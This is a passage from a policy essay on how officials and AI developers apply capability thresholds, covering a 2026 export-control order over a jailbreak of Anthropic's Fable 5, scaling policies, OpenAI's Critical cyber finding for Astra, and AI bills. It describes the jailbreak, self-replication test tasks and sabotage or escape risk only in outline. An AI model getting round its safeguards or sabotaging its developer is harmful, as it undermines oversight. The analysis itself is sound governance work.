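According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the government's side. He said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It complained that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. A person close to the company told Reuters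 that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. It reports that three less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that all eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no more help than other available models would have. Anthropic has the most to gain from this comparison, but outsiders who had the Amazon report could repeat it.

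Officials may instead have been concerned about what the next gap in Fable 5's safeguards would expose. Fable 5 contained the abilities of Mythos 5 behind those safeguards, and somebody had just found a gap in them, so a cautious official could reasonably worry whether or not the Amazon technique gave any uplift. No published text settled whether the government had to know of a real danger, as Anthropic's argument assumed, or whether a foreseeable one was enough, as the government's actions implied.

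Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are compatible, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the government hasn't published the evaluation that would show how it weighed the safeguards. Kessler also confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, hadn't formally reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require a formal review.

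### What ended the order

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter allowing more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter didn't mention Fable 5, although that model had more safeguards. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

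By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming work. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter, as reported in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

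Another developer can't tell from this how to avoid such an order or get one lifted. The classifier may have been enough, or the promises may have mattered more. Only one of the promises was specifically about the safety of these two models.

### Criticism of the missing criteria

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute to set a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that if officials withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible, but called the order a "standardless export letter" and wanted Congress to write a proper framework.

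*The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, focuses on unequal treatment. The same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet the government put no controls on that model. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the June order, but without published criteria, officials can't easily prove that it didn't, which harms both the government and Anthropic.

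At Kessler's hearing, Democrats complained that enforcement was ad hoc and that major policy was being made in private letters. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", and that companies now knew his bureau could limit their models if they ignored the voluntary review. The letter's one clear advantage was that it worked within hours, when a new rule would have taken months. If the Amazon technique had exposed everything Mythos 5 could do, few people would have wanted to wait for a comment period.

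Critics have suggested ways to make the process less arbitrary without slowing it down. Just Security wanted the department to say publicly what the threat was, what steps would end it, and whether other models had the same weakness. Mayer Brown pointed to a temporary category in the export control list, where the department could publish the technical limits that worry it. De Mooy would require every review to end in one of a few defined results, from full release to restriction, and would require officials to name the law that allows any longer restriction.

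Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily people can find the technique. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison of eight models is correct. The scale would have made both sides in the June dispute argue about the same four criteria, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself, because somebody still has to choose the score at which a government should act.

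## How AI developers judge thresholds written in words

Officials had little practice in judging dangerous models when they ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, but developers had more. Since 2023, the leading companies have published safety policies with their own thresholds, mostly written in words, and before each major release they have had to decide whether a model had reached one. No court interprets these policies, and companies can rewrite them, but their use shows how people apply open standards to AI models when the decision affects a launch.

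### If-then commitments and tripwires

Most of the policies take a form that Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it in 2023, calls an if-then commitment. He explains in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, that if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place and must delay release or further development until it does. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that even a determined user reliably fails to get that advice, and that thieves are very unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

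People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can support the same commitment, because those who expect danger soon also expect the protections to start soon, while sceptics expect to pay for little beyond the testing.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, found that the companies' thresholds left "a lot of room for interpretation" about how to test for them. He proposed six "tripwires" as a starting point for debate. One is the ability to advise a non-expert on a basic chemical or biological weapon, and another is the ability to help a moderately resourced state develop an advanced one. Two more concern hacking, one concerns persuasion, and one concerns automating AI research. He looked for threats with at least a small chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

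Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. In the limit eval for basic weapons, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but testers would have no practical way left to show it, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act. Tests that are easier to run can be used to show that a model would fail the limit eval. The wording of the tripwire remains an open standard, but the developer has said in advance what evidence would decide whether to treat a model as having crossed it.

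### Five placeholder tasks

Anthropic's first policy (Anthropic, 2023) set up "AI safety levels" (ASLs) modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. One threshold for the third level, ASL-3, was written in words. A model met it if access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. The other threshold was numerical and close to a named protocol. A model met it by passing at least 50% of a list of tasks, which counted as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

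The appendix listed five tasks, each meant to take an expert between two and eight hours. In one, the model had to write a program that spread to poorly secured computers. Testers gave the model ten attempts per task, with up to about $1,000 of computing per attempt, and a single success counted as a pass. This trigger was strict, since a model with only a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass a given task about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Anthropic reasoned that its engineers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher with little effort.

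The appendix also covered many of the details that Protocol P left open, including the prompts, extra training, refusals and memorised answers. But Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them. If a model reached the 50% cut-off before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too conservative. If Anthropic decided that it had, the company could write new tests, update the policy and resume training.

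### Why Anthropic gave up the list

A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) stopped using prespecified tests as the trigger. The company now had to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's reasons were that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger justified, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It had also concluded that the level of autonomy in the 2023 list didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. It had chosen that level as a trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more.

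Experience with the first policy also played a part. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) disclosed that the company had finished one set of tests three days late and had used different tasks from the listed ones. On its policy page, Anthropic adds that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. The same experience could also support naming tests in the policy, since the substitution counted as a possible lapse only because the old policy had listed the tasks. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic could change its tests without departing from the policy.

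By February 2026, the worded thresholds had also proved hard to apply. When Anthropic (2026) explained version 3 of the policy, it reported that capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

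Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and said one company would find it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to provide the protections needed at higher levels alone. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Its promises to delay now depend largely on competitors. For example, they apply if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, and lapse once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

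Some numerical thresholds remain, but they are hard to apply. The 2024 policy set a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, defined as compressing two years of average progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute grew about 35-fold in an average year, so the threshold was roughly 35², or about 1,000-fold, in one year. In April 2026 it clarified that doubling the rate of progress means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities grow, not doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up that growth much less. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Somebody still has to judge whether AI caused the acceleration.

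### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under a note to the 2024 policy, assessors imagine people with funding and up to a year to spend, and compare what they could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023.

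Nobody could measure that directly, so Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence. In one trial, described in the model's system card (a report that developers publish with a release), participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. This trial assessed only written plans, and the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer found no significant benefit from models of the same generation.

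Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4, and under its policy that was enough to apply the safeguards. It added classifiers to block dangerous requests about weapons and strengthened its protection against theft of the weights. It ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that it released the same day.

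Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed what the stricter level required. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company called this a minor revision and logged it publicly. The change may have been sensible, but it shows that a developer can weaken a threshold by relaxing the requirements it triggers, as well as by changing the threshold itself.

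### Claude Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic had rewritten that threshold two weeks before. In the April edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since 26 May it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. The model would have to enable this team to manage everything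 from design to release without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, as it would otherwise need to do.

The published finding about Mythos 5 sounds much closer to the April wording than to the new one. That doesn't prove that the model would have crossed the old threshold, because the old text required weapons far worse than COVID-19 and the new one requires only comparable damage. Anthropic reduced the amount of damage required but apparently increased the amount of help required. It explained in its log that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic called it a clarification. There is a good argument for the new wording, because a statistics program can significantly help a team of experts without replacing the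 specialist they lack. But a developer that changes a threshold so soon before applying it should publish its finding under both versions, so that readers can see whether the change affected the result.

Testing whether a model meets the new wording is also difficult. For a similar tripwire, Karnofsky suggests giving a model to people like the staff of a second-rank weapons programme and setting them harmless tasks that normally require top experts. He cites the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists with new PhDs to design a nuclear bomb without classified information. The experiment took about three years, much longer than a frontier model stays on the market.

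Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, so the company's plan for novel weapons didn't apply. Under that plan, Anthropic would have extended its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and advised policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. It recommends that the industry go further, with safeguards that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

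OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Safeguards are required before release for High models and during development for Critical ones. OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

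On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported that the company paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later, the company began offering customers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios.

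The assessor has to interpret several of these words. "Many" systems could mean five or fifty. "Hardened" is relative, and the simulated networks in AISI's published tests had no active defenders. If a model broke into four well-protected systems out of ten, one assessor could rate it Critical because it succeeded against real defences, while another could decide it was not Critical because it usually failed.

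### Precautionary and positive findings

| Model | Capability in question | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with weapons for people with basic training | Cannot rule out | Stricter safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Substitute for experts in novel weapons | Not crossed | No extra protections for novel weapons |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical cyber ability | Cannot rule out | Pause on internal work without strengthened controls |
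| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical cyber ability | Crossed | Full abilities only for a few testers |

"Cannot rule out" is a good standard when missing a danger does far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution. With the invented figures used earlier, a developer should restrict a model once the chance of danger passes about 5%, and waiting for a positive finding would mean acting much too late. OpenAI has used the same approach at its High level. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

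But neither company attaches a probability to the phrase, so one assessor may feel unable to rule out a danger that is 1% likely, and another only one that is 20% likely. As models improve, assessors may also reach this finding for every new model, and the threshold would then no longer help to distinguish between models.

Precautionary findings are also less persuasive to outsiders. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act, but it concedes that its own uncertainty weakened its public case. A government has less reason to impose costs on the whole industry when a developer says it can't rule out a dangerous capability than when it says a model has one.

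OpenAI moved from one kind of finding to the other in 25 days, whereas Anthropic still described its position on biology as a "zone of ambiguity" nine months after releasing Opus 4. The difference in subject probably explains much of this gap, because testers can check a break-in quickly but a biological trial takes months.

### Whether another assessor would agree

To repeat the Opus 4 judgement, an outsider would need the test results, a version of the model without safeguards, and the full meaning of "significantly help", part of which Anthropic keeps confidential. In a note to its 2024 policy, the company said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and instead kept a list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Although there are good reasons not to publish such a list, the public can therefore check only whether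 Anthropic followed its procedure, not whether it reached the right answer.

Different companies might also disagree about the same model, because they ask different questions. Karnofsky set their early biology thresholds side by side.

| Company | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A non-expert | "Significantly enabling" | "Other means" |
| OpenAI | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field | "Meaningfully improved assistance" | Not stated in the threshold |
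| Anthropic | Probably non-state attackers at first | "Substantially increase the risk" | Access to search engines and textbooks |

The comparison in the last column could decide a case. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of amateurs succeed at a task using the online resources of 2023, 35% with the best model already on sale, and 40% with a new one. Measured against 2023, the new model doubles the success rate. If "other means" includes models already on sale, it adds only five percentage points. In 2023 Anthropic refused to count other companies' models in the comparison, because that would encourage a race to the bottom in which each developer used the others' models to excuse its own. If a regulator adopted "compared with other means" without defining it, developers would choose what to compare against.

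A regulator could measure how much assessors differ by giving two companies the same files on 20 models and asking each which ones it would restrict. Suppose each restricts 12 and they agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. Two assessors who each picked 12 at random would agree 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

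(0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38.

That would be weak support for letting either company's judgement determine what the law restricts. Anthropic expects this kind of disagreement and warns in the July edition of its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's".

### Who decides, and who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's risk reports and the releases that depend on them. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve. At OpenAI, a group of employees advises, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

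The people who judge these thresholds at AI developers know the models better than anyone outside, but they are also responsible for revenue. In the earlier example, three months of delay cost a developer $300 million, and the developer can interpret words such as "significantly" in a way that avoids that cost without lying. Developers may sometimes have the opposite incentive, because calling a model too dangerous for general release also advertises how powerful it is. Karnofsky's writing on thresholds calls for similar caution, since he is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

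Anthropic has tried to bring in independent reviewers. Under the April edition of its policy, reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or family or romantic ties to its staff, and they should have reasons to be candid. They see a nearly complete risk report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. At the end of April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

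A review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic's leadership decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, which is itself an open standard, so the company's judgment helps determine whether its use of other open standards must be reviewed. A third party reviews compliance every year, but checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

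Voluntary reviews have already tested some of Anthropic's reasoning. METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work. In October 2025 it agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. An outside expert can therefore agree with a conclusion and still help improve the argument for it. But that review was about sabotage and came five months after the model's release, so it couldn't have changed the decision on biological weapons.

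### The developers' reply

Developers answer that no single test is enough to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic thinks the science of evaluation is too immature to give definitive results, and that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed one. The gap between the results of the written tests and those of the laboratory trial supports this view.

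This is a good argument for weighing all the evidence, but it doesn't show that the developer should do the weighing. Anthropic largely agrees. In its 2026 policy, it suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether those developers' arguments are adequate. National regulation could provide for this, and in the shorter run auditors or standards bodies might review the arguments under voluntary schemes.

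Developers could also commit to more in advance without relying on a single test. Before testing a model, a company could give an outside body the threshold's current wording, the comparison it will use and a description of the results that would change its judgment. It could still depart from that plan if the evidence was unexpected, but it would have to explain why.

By February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automated AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For that reason, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Deciding whether one model is clearly more capable than another still takes judgement, but outsiders can run both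 models and compare them.

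## How laws and bills combine fixed tests with open standards

When Anthropic or OpenAI writes a threshold in words, the company also decides whether its model has crossed it. A statute has to work on companies that would prefer a different answer. Legislators have mostly dealt with this by using a number to determine which models or companies the law covers and general words to describe the danger. None of the statutes and bills discussed here names a capability test and a passing score, but they differ a great deal in how much depends on the number that determines coverage.

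### Two early attempts

Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used both a verbal definition and numerical thresholds. The definition covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. In practice, developers could use these thresholds to work out whether they had to report a model, without deciding whether it was dangerous.

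The first version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one of those on commonly used benchmarks. The performance clause would have covered efficient models that needed less compute. But the bill didn't name the benchmarks, and no model had passed 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to compare its model with one that nobody had trained. The legislature dropped the clause before the bill reached the governor. The final text covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, which a developer could check from its own records.

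### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act ties a number more closely to an open standard. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. With the notice, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

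The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 in that class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
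- its reach in the European market
- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight these criteria. Its only figure concerns reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations therefore has to show that the model does not belong in the class, while the Commission has to justify adding a smaller model.

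The presumption concerns how advanced a model is, not how dangerous it is. A model that helps novices grow viruses but trails the frontier by two years might not have high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them, and the Commission would have to rely on the model's impact instead. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but the model isn't banned. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act gives this most severe measure its vaguest condition, "where necessary and appropriate".

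### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties and must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law describes as "foreseeable and material". Each company chooses its own thresholds but must follow the framework it publishes.

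New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 now both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to set their scope and describe risk in general terms. The final text of the RAISE Act dropped the earlier version's ban on deploying a model that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

| Law | Fixed element | Open element | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
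| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Tasks that pose a "serious risk" | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations | "High-impact capabilities" and the Annex XIII criteria | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 operations | Catastrophic risk | Transparency and incident reports |

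In California and New York, the main duties apply whether or not anyone has proved that a particular model is dangerous. The vague wording is therefore fairly harmless, because a company that misjudges what "material" means will usually end up with a poor report rather than lose a product. The wording matters much more when a regulator can use it to stop a model.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

A bill now before Congress would give officials that power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They had released a broader draft in June and, according to Capitol Releases, spent seven weeks revising it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

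| Tier | Condition | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
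| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company can check all of these figures in its accounts. But the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that had raised and spent $12 billion without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier, and no verifier would examine it.

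The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the thresholds at least every two years and take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers build capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds.

### Licensed verifiers

The bill leaves most of the judgement about risk to independent verification organizations, private bodies that the Under Secretary licenses. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary grants a licence after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. A licensed verifier could therefore use Protocol P without any legislator voting on it.

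A very large developer must hire one of these organizations and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will carry out any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must send a further report within seven days.

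The verifier has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, the simplest reading is

B > p × L.

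Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $30 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster (invented figures). The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It passes even if the developer has not installed a $50 million safeguard that would halve the risk. That omission would probably fail a test of reasonable care, because the safeguard costs a hundredth of the $5 billion in expected losses that it would prevent. Optimistic forecasts of benefits also make a model more likely to pass the formula, and the developer will have the most detailed forecasts.

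The bill also leaves unclear what happens to a developer that fails the assessment. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the required responses. It lists no fine for leaving mitigation below the acceptable level, although it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without strong rules, a developer could file an honest statement that it disagrees with its verifier and continue as before.

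The bill is much firmer about urgent danger. If the verifier determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Suspension for 45 and 90 days

The Secretary can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers all three tiers and doesn't require a referral. The definition of catastrophic risk uses California's figures for deaths and damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

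An order is provisional at first and based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. If the Secretary serves an order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on that day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then. A final order issued on 12 April would last 90 days, until 11 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to another 90 days, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

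A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met. A developer can apply to have an order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Ignoring an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators risk up to ten years in prison.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This puts the burden on the government, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* emphasises, but the burden isn't heavy. "Adequate" seems to require less than proof that something is more likely than not, and the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, decides whether the evidence is adequate. Except for constitutional claims, the developer can't go to court until there is a final order. The judge may then overturn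 the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so in court the developer has to show that the government acted unlawfully.

The bill also links this open finding to fixed tests. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the question, the government must apply them to the model before making a finding and attach the results. The results don't bind the Secretary. If Protocol P were a published method and a model scored 55%, the Secretary could still suspend the model based on a trial with volunteers, but would have to attach the score, which the developer's lawyers could then cite. This requirement may discourage the Secretary from publishing any methods, since without them the government has one fewer step to complete and one fewer result to explain.

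### Supporters and critics

Supporters like the bill because it doesn't name a test. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks and praises it for licensing verifiers instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods and that the government can revoke the licence of one whose work fails. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road". The bill's tiers are clear, but its standard is hardly so, because it requires weighing anticipated benefits against catastrophic risk.

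Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little to counter "dangers of advanced AI". A more specific objection to the July bill is that the power to suspend a model comes too late. No developer needs approval before release, and up to six months may pass between a verifier's regular reports. If a company publishes a model's weights in the second month, a suspension in the sixth won't recall the copies. The virus example raises another problem. An amateur might need a year to produce anything, so when a model gives the decisive advice, the deaths may be too far off to count as imminent.

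The bill's wording partly answers this. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a present risk of harm that is still a year away. The Secretary may also act against development and internal use, before the public has the model. But a developer would reply that "imminent" must add a further requirement, since nearly every catastrophic risk from an existing model is already present. If a court agreed, the government would have to wait for evidence of an actual plot. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence on whether the risk or the harm must be close in time.

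Another objection is that verifiers have no agreed measurements to use. Anthropic considers the science of evaluation too immature for definitive results, and licensing verifiers doesn't change that. One verifier might use written virology questions and another a laboratory trial, and the studies of novices suggest that they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A developer that chooses its verifier could pick one whose method favours it. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

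Fathom responds that a bad verifier loses its licence. The bill does require revocation if models that a verifier approved turn out to have unacceptable risks, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But bad verifiers would be hard to detect. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could approve models for years without one. The bill's best protection is probably a provision that lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If officials regularly had a second organization repeat the work, they could measure how often verifiers disagree, but the bill doesn't require them to do this.

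Under this wording, information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same answers, an argument that developers' policies often left open. But the clause on weapons covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's chatbot makes the help publicly available.

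### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, stopping a model would require a court order. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft, drawing on a Politico report of 16 October.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk |
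| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
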